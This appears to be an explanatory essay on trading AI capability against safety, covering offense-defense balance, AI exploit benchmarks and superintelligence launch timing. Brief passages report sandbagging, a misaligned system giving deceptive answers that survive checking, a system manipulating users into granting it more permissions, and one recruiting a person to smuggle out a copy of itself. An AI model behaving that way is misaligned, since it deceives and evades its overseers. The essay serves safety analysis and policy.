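# Whether powerful AI can be made safer without being made weaker

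## What it means to make a system safer or weaker

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most current work concerns general-purpose AI systems, which perform many kinds of tasks, from repairing software to answering biology questions. These systems increasingly work as agents, taking many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Many of their abilities are dual use, meaning that people can use the same knowledge or skill to protect or to harm. For example, a system that finds software flaws can help a company fix them or help a thief break in.

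One way to reduce the danger from an AI system is capability reduction, which means making the system able to do less, either overall or in one field such as virology. Another is to leave its abilities as they are and change how it tends to behave, who can use it, what it can access, or how well everyone else has prepared. Both approaches can prevent harm, but they differ in what happens to the good the system would otherwise have done.

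*Safe but useless*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI, uses the example of safety scissors. These are just sharp enough to cut paper, but they can still do some damage if someone works at it. Encasing the blades in foam rubber removes the danger, but the scissors can then no longer cut paper. They could perhaps still cut clay, but *Safe but useless* argues that this doesn't count in their favour until someone names something very useful that cutting clay would accomplish.

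Operators who do not trust a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could let it tell them only whether a given theorem follows from the standard axioms of set theory. A separate program would check the proof, so the operators could believe a "yes", and this single bit of information would give the system very little to manipulate them with. The arrangement is probably safe, but nobody knows how to use it to save the world. Arbital's extreme example is a rock, which it describes as the ideal model of an agent with maximum safety and minimum usefulness.

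In this story, the only thing to adjust is the scissors' sharpness. Without dulling them, a parent could also keep the scissors on a high shelf or teach a child how to carry them. AI offers still more options, because training can shape an AI system's tendencies. The ideal in Arbital's description of "advanced safety" is the opposite of the rock: an agent that can do anything and chooses to do what its programmer wants.

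### What harm depends on

*Capability* is what a system can do when it is well equipped and trying, regardless of what it is inclined to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a similar philosophical definition: a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A chatbot that refuses every request for malicious code may still be able to write it, and a test that records only the refusals will miss that ability. The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025), a guide for AI companies on complying with the EU's AI Act, therefore asks testers to work at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as a realistic wrongdoer would. It also asks them to guard against "sandbagging", where a model scores below its true ability.

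*Disposition*, which researchers mostly call propensity, is what a system tends to do with its capabilities in actual use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses propensities in relation to loss of control, where AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. It describes the study of propensities as research into how often, and why, systems use the capabilities that could undermine control.

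Capability and disposition can be separated in practice as well as in definition. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models them with differently shaped curves. More capability always raises the chance of success at a task, but too much or too little of a disposition can cause failure, so its curve is shaped like a hill. In the paper's example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless system picks the 1 per cent chance and an over-cautious one picks the certain $10, so both miss the best option even if their arithmetic is flawless.

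Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of language models towards one extreme or the other on four dispositions, including risk aversion and a tendency to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. Dispositions estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and capability and disposition together predicted it better than either did alone. The dispositions were mild (one was a preference for red over blue), and the researchers deliberately wrote easy questions so that limited ability would not interfere. The experiment therefore supports measuring capability and disposition separately, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone can measure a disposition to deceive in a system that recognises the test.

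*Access* covers who may use a system and in what form, as well as the tools and permissions that people give the system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the range of user access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that anyone may download and modify. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish a system's affordances, the resources and opportunities through which it can affect the world, from its permissions, which are its authorisations to use them. For example, an agent's connection to a company's bank account is an affordance, while its permissions determine whether it may send money without asking.

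*Hardening* means making a threat's likely targets more difficult to harm. Against AI-assisted cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues list measures such as multi-factor authentication and regular searches for weaknesses that defenders can patch before an attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to write phishing emails that target a company's staff. The company can train its employees, install tools that flag suspicious messages, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files. These measures leave the AI itself unchanged, and Bernardi and colleagues compare this approach to adapting to climate change rather than cutting emissions. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is little concrete evidence so far of how well most hardening measures work against AI threats, though cybersecurity practices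 are more mature than the rest.

For a criminal to shut down a hospital's computers with the help of an AI system, all four conditions have to hold. The system has to be able to find a way in. The criminal has to want the attack, and the system has to go along with the request. The criminal needs access to the system, and one of them needs a connection to the hospital. The hospital's network has to have a security flaw that nobody has fixed. If any of these is missing, this particular attack fails. Making the system safer can mean working on any of the four conditions, while making it weaker works only on the first.

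Official documents use much the same list. Bengio and colleagues say loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. The *Code of Practice* sorts sources of risk into capabilities, propensities and affordances, and its affordances include the vulnerability of the environment that a model might affect.

Multiplying the factors in the list is reasonable for one simple route to harm, since a zero anywhere gives zero harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against doing this for AI risk in general, because different routes depend on different factors. For example, a person can do severe harm with a system that has hardly any autonomy. The factors also affect one another. Stix and colleagues raise the possibility that a highly advanced system could manipulate its users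 into granting it more tools and permissions, in which case greater capability would also bring greater access.

### Misuse and misalignment

The question of whether anyone would do the harm has two quite different answers, depending on where the bad aim comes from. *Misuse* is harm done because a person directs a system to do it. *Misalignment* is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, put the contrast in terms of the adversary: in misuse it is the user, in misalignment it is the AI. Their example of misuse is a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Their example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers which survive human checking, although it knows them to be wrong. (They treat honest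 mistakes, and harms that arise from many parties interacting with no single one at fault, as separate problems.)

Neither "misuse" nor "alignment" is an entirely precise term. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, but acknowledges that people disagree about what counts as harmful. Alignment is always to someone. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends it to pursue.

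The phrase "to a party" explains why fixing one problem can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Suppose a developer trains a system to follow its users' intentions more faithfully. An honest user then faces less risk that the system will pursue a goal of its own, but a criminal gets a more dependable tool. According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), misuse "presupposes a kind of alignment" between what the AI brings about and what its user wants. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that alignment techniques can increase the risk of misuse, by an amount that depends on the technique and on who is in a position to exploit it.

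A system aligned to its developer can refuse to help a criminal, if the developer intended it to. But its safety then depends entirely on the developer, just as the safety of Arbital's ideal agent depends on the programmer whose wishes it carries out.

Checking customers' identities keeps known criminals from using a system, but it does nothing about a misaligned system used by a respectable hospital. Limiting the system's permissions does help in that case. Uuk and colleagues note that sufficient safety measures might keep even an unaligned system under control.

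Capability reduction has the advantage of protecting against both misuse and misalignment. A system that cannot design a weapon will not design one for a terrorist or for purposes of its own, so nobody has to work out beforehand which of the two to fear. Hardening has the same advantage, since a patched server resists both human and AI intruders. It also helps with mixed cases, such as the one Shah and colleagues describe in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out a copy of itself.

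### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up, and only how they change matters. Suppose people bring a system 1,000 cybersecurity tasks a year, 960 of them protective and 40 malicious. The system succeeds at half of the tasks it attempts. Each protective success prevents one unit of harm, and each malicious success causes ten, because an attack on an unprepared victim tends to do a lot of damage.

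The system then prevents 480 units of harm a year (half of 960) and causes 200 (half of 40, times ten). One way to reduce the harm it causes is to halve its capability, so that it succeeds at a quarter of its tasks. Another is to halve the misuse, for instance by vetting users so that only 20 malicious tasks get through and other users are unaffected.

| | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Balance |
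|---|---|---|---|
| System as it is | 480 | 200 | +280 |
| Capability halved | 240 | 100 | +140 |
| Misuse halved | 480 | 100 | +380 |

Both measures reduce the harm caused from 200 to 100, but weakening the system also removes 240 units of protection, which leaves the public worse off than if nobody had done anything. The harm column alone doesn't show this difference.

Real vetting also turns away some honest people. It is still better than halving the system's capability if it prevents fewer than half of the protective tasks, but it is better than doing nothing only if it prevents fewer than 200 of the 960, or about 21 per cent. A measure that prevents between 21 and 50 per cent of them is better than weakening the system but worse than doing nothing.

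Other invented examples would favour weakening more. If each malicious success causes 30 units of harm, the original system does more damage than good, 600 against 480. Halving its capability then improves the balance from −120 to −60, although halving the misuse improves it far more, to +180. Weakening also helps more if the system has to succeed at two steps to complete a malicious task but only one to complete a protective task. Halving the success rate at each step then cuts the harm by three quarters and the protection by only half. A modest loss of capability can therefore make a system much safer where attacks are long and difficult and defence is comparatively simple.

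Most of these sums depend on two factual questions. The first is how often protective abilities are also harmful ones. The example assumed that they always are, so nobody could weaken the attacker's tool without weakening the defender's. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) holds that most capabilities can be dangerous in some application and that some "dangerous capabilities" can do good, which suggests a large overlap but does not measure it. Where the overlap is small, a developer could remove the harmful abilities and lose little.

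The other question is how much protection each way of lowering risk takes away. This loss is part of what researchers call the safety tax, the useful performance lost to a safety measure. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which restricting capabilities may reduce use more than misuse. They still defend such restrictions where the potential harm is high, other measures fall short and a targeted restriction is available. Bernardi and colleagues write that restrictions on what AI systems can do, and on who can get them, will often be "blunt instruments". Removing a model's knowledge of virology, or filtering its answers on the subject, could hinder a bioterrorist, but it could also hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease.

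## Why the ability to stop a threat is often the ability to cause one

In the summer of 1994, as a comet approached Jupiter, some scientists and defence officials wanted governments to develop ways of pushing an asteroid off a collision course with Earth. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, urged them to wait. They argued that anyone who could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and that this ability might be more dangerous than the asteroids themselves.

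They estimated that an asteroid would have to be about 1.5 kilometres across to cause a global catastrophe. Such an impact would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT and probably kill more than a billion people, but it happens only once in several hundred thousand years. If the interval is 500,000 years, the chance of an impact in any given century is 1 in 5,000. If each impact kills 1.5 billion people, the long-run average is 3,000 deaths a year, compared with about 3 million a year from smoking at the time.

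Deliberate misuse could come much sooner. Sagan and Ostro describe how engineers could nudge an asteroid with a series of nuclear explosions, measuring its orbit after each one. With two colleagues, they calculated that explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer one asteroid, 1991 OA, into Earth when it passes in 2070. Among the 100 or so large asteroids then known, only about one a century would pass close enough to be steered into Earth. But astronomers thought about 2,000 existed, and with a nearly complete map an attacker might need only a few years to pick one and send it into Earth.

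Their advice was to make the map anyway and leave the deflector unbuilt. A survey would cost about $300 million and find over 95 per cent of the asteroids at least a kilometre across within 30 years. It would probably give decades of warning, which is enough time to build a deflector if anyone ever needs one. (This doesn't work for comets from the outer solar system, which astronomers may see only a few months ahead. Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against those was probably unaffordable and would bring even less acceptable risks.)

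The comparison depends on the chance that someone would misuse a deflector, which nobody knew. Suppose that a deflector would stop every natural impact and that a deliberate impact would be just as deadly. Having one ready would make the world less safe if the yearly chance of a deliberate impact were above 1 in 500,000, the chance of a natural one. Sagan and Ostro thought it was probably well above that. They pointed to rulers such as Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of his own country. His order makes the motive believable, but it is weak evidence that someone with that motive would choose an asteroid.

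*Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, by the donor-advising charity Founders Pledge, replies that deflecting an asteroid away from Earth is a different task from aiming one at it. A simple push may be enough for a defender, who only needs the asteroid to miss Earth, but an attacker has to hit a small target in a very large space and may need to track the asteroid precisely and correct its course repeatedly.

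Sagan and Ostro conceded that aiming an asteroid is harder than deflecting one, though not by orders of magnitude. Their figure of 60 megatons doesn't settle this, because it measures the energy an attacker needs, not the accuracy. But their careful method of deflection, with a measurement after every explosion, would give its operators much of the tracking and correction that aiming requires. It would therefore make a better weapon than a crude deflector, which would be a poor one.

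Asteroids have other drawbacks as weapons even if they are easy to aim. An attacker can use an asteroid only once, can hardly hide it and can't confine the damage to an enemy. Even a very fast asteroid, moving at 240,000 miles an hour, would take over 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth, and the victim could push it away in that time. Anyone able to redirect a large asteroid could probably make a cheaper weapon of mass destruction, such as a contagious pathogen. Founders Pledge also argues that armies want weapons with specific military uses, but calls this its weakest objection because the Soviet Union developed biological weapons of doubtful military value.

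The argument that a victim could push the asteroid away again assumes that the victim also has a deflector. It is therefore a reason to spread the technology among several countries, which Sagan and Ostro considered and dismissed as unrealistic. Even so, the reply is more convincing for the next few decades. Defense and attack share a technology, but an attacker would also need precise aim and a reason to prefer asteroids to much easier weapons.

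### Turning control the other way

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has worked on quantum computing, makes a much broader claim than Sagan and Ostro: any deep enough understanding of reality is dual use. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) His main historical example is quantum mechanics, which helped produce semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. He argues that nobody could have had those benefits without the danger.

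*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) illustrates this with virus design. Doctors already use altered viruses as medicines. The gene therapy Zolgensma uses one to treat spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Some biologists hope that AI models will eventually let them name the properties they want in a virus and receive a design. To make good therapies, they would have to control how the virus avoids the immune system, how often it has lethal side effects and how fast it spreads. Someone who can adjust these properties to help a patient can often adjust them to do harm. Some properties hardly need adjusting, since therapies and pathogens both have to get past the immune system.

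In a footnote, Nielsen concedes that this is "obviously only a heuristic", though a powerful one. It doesn't directly fit his own example of nuclear weapons, which depend on a chain reaction that sets in abruptly, not on turning a dial the wrong way. He falls back on the more general claim that deep understanding comes before all its applications, good and bad, and that so far the two have been thoroughly mixed. He writes that whether such understanding tends to produce more good than bad is an empirical question about our universe.

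Even when the same knowledge can be used to cause a threat or to stop it, the two uses may not be equally easy. Sometimes harm is easier. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), even a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a somewhat weaker model. In that case, giving defenders the better model would not be enough. Other knowledge is much more useful for protection than for harm. For example, engineers who learn which filters remove viruses from the air learn very little about how to make a virus more dangerous.

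### Finding, fixing and exploiting software flaws

In software, attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver can report which ranges of the data have arrived. OpenBSD's code checked the end of each reported range but not the start.

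*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could crash the computer by reporting a start so far out of range that the computer's arithmetic overflowed. Two conditions that should never hold together then both appeared true, which caused the crash. Anyone who understands this knows how to prevent the attack, by checking the start, and also how to carry it out, by sending a bad one.

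After that, the work differs. A defender has to write a patch, test it, and install it on every affected computer or persuade other people to. An attacker has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, and get it to a target without being detected. Crashing a computer may take little more than the flaw itself. Taking control of one often means combining several flaws, such as one that reveals where the system keeps something in memory and another that lets the attacker overwrite it.

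Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software vulnerabilities. According to Carlini and colleagues, who tested the model for the company, this skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it much better at patching vulnerabilities. If they are right, a company that makes its model better at programming also makes it better at hacking, even if it doesn't intend to.

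Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, although the test left out some of the browser's defences.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result shows a danger to weakly defended networks but does not show how the model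 would do against well-defended ones.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how Mythos Preview did on two of the harder exploitation tests built by researchers at several universities. The model ran code of its choice through 21 of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. On a broader set of 898 flaws with a two-hour limit, it exploited 157 in the intended way, while Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

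The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models is less clear for finding flaws, the step that attack and defence share, than for exploiting them. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the AI research group Epoch AI, treats the two skills separately. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months. As for finding flaws, the number of serious flaws reported at 21 notable organisations in May 2026 was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

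Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, ran other leading models in the same setup. The models found a fair number of the same flaws but did not link them into a working attack. It seems that attackers and defenders already had good tools for finding flaws, and that the clearest gain was in the attacker's task of linking them together.

But defenders can use exploits too. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that looked harmless in the code because a standard protection should have blocked any attack. They discovered that the protection was missing at that point only when they tried to exploit the flaw. Epoch AI likewise suggests that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it can build an exploit to check whether a flaw is real. Such checks can help a company with thousands of possible flaws and few engineers decide which ones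 to fix first. Only one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index explicitly measures defence, so it is much easier to say how much these models have helped attackers than how much they have helped defenders.

Defenders also have the slower job. When Anthropic published its first results, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws it had found. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. This used to be slow. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

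Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much AI shortens this delay. From 18 Firefox security patches, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits. The first took just under an hour, and the repaired version of the browser came out 18 days after that patch became public. From 21 Windows patches, the model built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Even a fairly quick automatic update service takes about seven days to offer a Windows patch to 90 per cent of the devices it covers. An attacker still has to find targets and avoid detection, but building the exploit, which used to need scarce experts, now takes hours.

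### Protection that is no use to an attacker

Some kinds of protection don't require the means of attack. Tools that detect attacks are much safer to share than tools that find opportunities for them. An alarm that detects an intruder on a network doesn't help other intruders get in, and a test that finds a new virus in a city's sewage doesn't help anyone make a virus. But the asteroid survey would help attackers because it lists objects they could use, and a program that scans software for flaws gives them a list of ways in.

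Vaccine development favors defenders only at a late stage. Vaccine designers study how a pathogen infects people and evades immunity, which an attacker would also like to know. A finished vaccine makes a poor weapon, although an attacker could use it to protect their own side before releasing the pathogen.

Formal verification is a cleaner case in software. It means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires for every possible input. A finished proof is useless to an attacker, although a failed attempt at one may reveal a flaw. A less demanding measure is to rewrite important programs in languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors. Xiao and colleagues recommend this because it reduces the number of flaws rather than only speeding up patches. Such guarantees don't extend to unprotected code. For example, Mythos Preview found a serious memory flaw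 in a program written in a memory-safe language, in a part where the programmers had to bypass the language's protections to work directly with memory.

Hardening can hold up even against a strong attacker. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did succeed in attacks that start from an ordinary account on the machine. Carlini and colleagues expect protections that block an attack outright to remain useful, but they expect those that only make an attack tedious to lose much of their value, because models get through tedious steps quickly.

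Nielsen compares this kind of protection to fire safety. People protect houses with safer building materials, fire codes and alarms, and nobody tries to make matches that can't burn down a house. Fire safety cost the United States more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. He suggests that people could secure buildings against disease similarly, and observes that high-containment laboratory space costs only a small multiple of ordinary property in San Francisco. The comparison also shows the weakness of relying on defence alone, because starting a fire costs almost nothing, while protecting a country against fire takes a lot of money and time.

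*My techno-optimism*, a 2023 essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that free societies do better where defence is easier than attack, as in mountainous Switzerland. Buterin therefore wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence, including air filtering, vaccines and stronger computer security, an approach he calls "d/acc". One attraction is that an air filter protects people without anyone having to decide beforehand who is dangerous. The approach also gives people something to build, unlike a plan that only slows AI down.

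The essay *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* objects that technologies have no fixed tendency towards attack or defence. Anti-ballistic missiles, for example, are designed for defence but can make war more likely. A country that can shoot down the other side's missiles has less to fear from retaliation, so its rival may worry that it will strike first. The essay favours diplomacy over invention but describes some defensive technology as very promising, especially in biology. That exception is reasonable, because an air filter in a school, unlike a missile shield, does not make it safer for its owner to attack.

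### When both sides get stronger

Defenders can also gain from a technology that attackers use just as much. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) concludes that in many cases, as both sides invest more in a conflict, the increase helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Their model of software is simple enough to work through. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them, the defender makes enough effort to find D, and each side's discoveries are random. The defender fixes every flaw he finds. On average, the attacker ends up with this many usable flaws:

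min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws, the smaller of N and A, because nobody can find more flaws than there are. The rest of the formula is the share of all flaws that the defender missed. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side can find | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

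When attackers and defenders each search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything he finds. As both search harder, the defender finds almost everything too. Curl, a widely used data-transfer tool whose code is among the most heavily checked, may be an example. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it, along with four false alarms, after developers had reportedly already used several other AI tools on the code.

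The model implies that capability reduction can help or hurt, depending on how good the tools already are and how thoroughly defenders use them. If a measure weakens everyone's tools so that each side finds 50 flaws instead of 90, the attacker's usable flaws rise from 9 to 25. If it lowers the number each side finds from 50 to 10, the attacker's usable flaws fall from 25 to 9.

But the model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. Suppose each side has found 90 flaws but the defender has installed fixes for only 30. The attacker then has 63 usable flaws, not 9. This is much closer to the situation Xiao and colleagues describe, in which AI speeds up discovery but installing fixes still takes days or weeks. To benefit from better tools, defenders also have to install fixes faster.

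Garfinkel and Dafoe examine some other assumptions themselves. If both sides use similar tools and find many of the same flaws, defenders do better than the formula suggests. If programmers add flaws faster than defenders find them, defenders never cover everything. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about organisations whose defences lag behind. Some leading companies will pay for the best available protection, but a small firm with old software may stay at the unfavourable end of the curve for years while its attackers' tools improve.

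The same reasoning applies beyond software. A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because an invader can go round it. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940. Extra investment helps the defender most once it closes the last gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this pattern may also hold for defence against drone swarms but probably doesn't for missile defence. Biology may be another exception. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* warns that spreading AI models could pose an unacceptable risk in fields that strongly favour attack, such as biotechnology.

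### A test for any capability

These cases suggest examining a capability by listing the steps that lead from it to protection and the steps that lead from it to harm, then asking which steps are on both lists, which are on only one, and whether defenders or attackers get through their separate steps faster.

A model that predicts how changes to a virus affect its spread could help both a vaccine maker and an attacker. To protect people, the vaccine maker still has to produce a candidate, test it on volunteers, manufacture it and deliver it to millions of people. The attacker has to make the virus and release it, which takes laboratory skill and materials but no safety trials. An attacker who has the skill and materials is probably faster, so much of the protection has to be in place before he starts. Weakening the model would slow some useful medicine, but it could prevent an attack for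 which a vaccine would arrive too late.

Protecting against a software flaw can take only days if the people responsible hurry. Giving defenders a head start of a few weeks may therefore do more good than weakening the tool, if they use the time to install fixes. A head start would do little to protect a hospital device that nobody can update.

The lists also need revising as models improve. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. At that point, defenders could have had most of the benefit from a model with little skill at exploitation. A month later the company announced Mythos Preview, which had both skills.

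## The argument that only a powerful system can stop some threats

Some people think a dangerous AI system may be worth building because nothing weaker could protect the world from certain threats. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Some threats could cause a catastrophe before governments and other human institutions manage to respond.
2. Weaker tools, including weaker AI systems, can't stop these threats either.
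3. A sufficiently powerful AI system could stop them.
4. So a society that goes without such a system remains exposed.

It follows that we are exposed without the system, but anyone who wants to justify building it also has to show that it would remove more danger than it brings. A town without a dam is exposed to floods, but it may still be right to refuse a dam that is likely to burst.

Premise 1 is plausible for at least a few threats. Astronomers might detect a comet from the outer solar system only a few months before impact, which is probably too late to build a defence from scratch. Premise 2 is much more ambitious, since it covers every treaty, vaccine, software patch and modest AI system that people might use instead.

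### Risks that build up and risks people take once

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying each day, and these chances add up. An operation is much more likely to kill the patient at once, but a patient who survives it can expect many more years. Bostrom thinks a world without superintelligence is in the patient's position. Disease, war and new weapons threaten it every year, and an aligned superintelligence could help with all of them, for example by countering new bioweapons.

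*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) uses the terms "state risk" and "transition risk". State risk comes from remaining in a dangerous condition, such as a world full of nuclear weapons, and it grows with every year spent there. Transition risk comes from making a change, such as launching a superintelligence, and people face it once. A society that worries only about transition risk may overlook the state risk that builds up while it waits.

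Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, he expects medicine to lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then lengthens the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, launching would lengthen the average life only if that risk were below one in three.

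The limits are this high because the calculation treats ageing as part of the disease. Most of the deaths it counts as preventable are ordinary ones, not deaths from the sudden catastrophes in premise 1. It also counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, and anyone who cares about that will accept far less risk.

Bostrom acknowledges this limitation. In his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had planned a second analysis, about minimising the risk of extinction, but left it out because the text was already so long. In the discussion of the paper, he adds that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent"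 in present circumstances.

### When to take the risk

A simpler example leaves out ordinary deaths and counts only catastrophes that end civilisation. Suppose that other causes bring a 0.2 per cent chance of such a catastrophe every year. A superintelligence launched today has a 10 per cent chance of causing one, and ten more years of safety research would lower this to 8 per cent. If the launch succeeds, it ends all the other risks. (The numbers are invented.)

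Launching today gives a 90.0 per cent chance of survival. A society that waits ten years has a 98.0 per cent chance of surviving the wait (0.998 to the power of ten) and then a 92 per cent chance of surviving the launch. Multiplying the two gives 90.2 per cent, so the choices are practically equal. Small changes to the numbers can change which choice is better.

| What changes | Survival if launched now | Survival if launched after the delay |
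|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| Background risk is 0.1% a year | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| Background risk is 1% a year | 90.0% | 83.2% |
| The delay lowers the launch risk to 5% | 90.0% | 93.1% |
| The delay lowers the launch risk only to 9% | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| The same research takes two years | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| The launch risk starts at 50% and falls to 40% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| The launch risk starts at 1% and falls to 0.8% | 99.0% | 97.2% |

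In the last two rows, as in the first, the delay removes a fifth of the launch risk, which justifies waiting ten years only if that risk is large enough. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of research raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than a year of background risk reduces it. In the original example, ten years of research raises that chance from 90 to 92 per cent, a relative increase of about 0.22 per cent a year. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the background risk is lower than that, and nobody can estimate the risk of civilisation ending so precisely.

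The same calculation explains Bostrom's impatience. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, more than ten times the 0.2 per cent background risk in the example. At that rate, the chance that a given person survives both the wait and the launch falls to about 71 per cent, so a delay has to add much more safety to be worthwhile. Even so, some delay is still best in many of his models. He finds that the longest delays make sense when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is hardly any, waiting achieves little.

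The example also assumes that a successful launch ends the background risk at once, which is a strong form of premise 3. If the new system only halved that risk, an early launch would give an 89.1 per cent chance of surviving the next ten years, down from 90.0. Waiting would still give 90.2 per cent, and the risk after those ten years would be the same either way, so waiting would be somewhat better. Part of the risk could well remain, because a superintelligence that designed a treatment for every new disease might still depend on factories, trials and willing governments to deliver it.

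However, the example assumes that nobody else launches a system during the delay. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a careless rival does, and that the rival's system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of survival after the delay then drops to about 86 per cent, which makes a pause by one careful developer much less attractive than a pause by everyone.

Bostrom prefers to move quickly until a highly capable system exists and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, researchers could study the real system instead of guessing about it from weaker ones, and use its abilities in their safety work. He assumes this work would progress very rapidly for weeks or months, then fast for perhaps another year, before returns diminish. Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts months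 or a few years.

This result depends heavily on an assumed burst of progress, which nobody has observed. A late pause also requires the people in charge to stop when they are closest to success. Bostrom models safety tests that lead to a quick launch if the system passes and a longer delay if it fails, but he adds that the tests are valuable only if decision-makers will act on them. He also notes that a pause could go wrong by prolonging the world's exposure to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced. This is the necessity argument again, and it is a reason for a shorter pause only if more advanced AI would reduce those dangers.

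### The vulnerable world hypothesis

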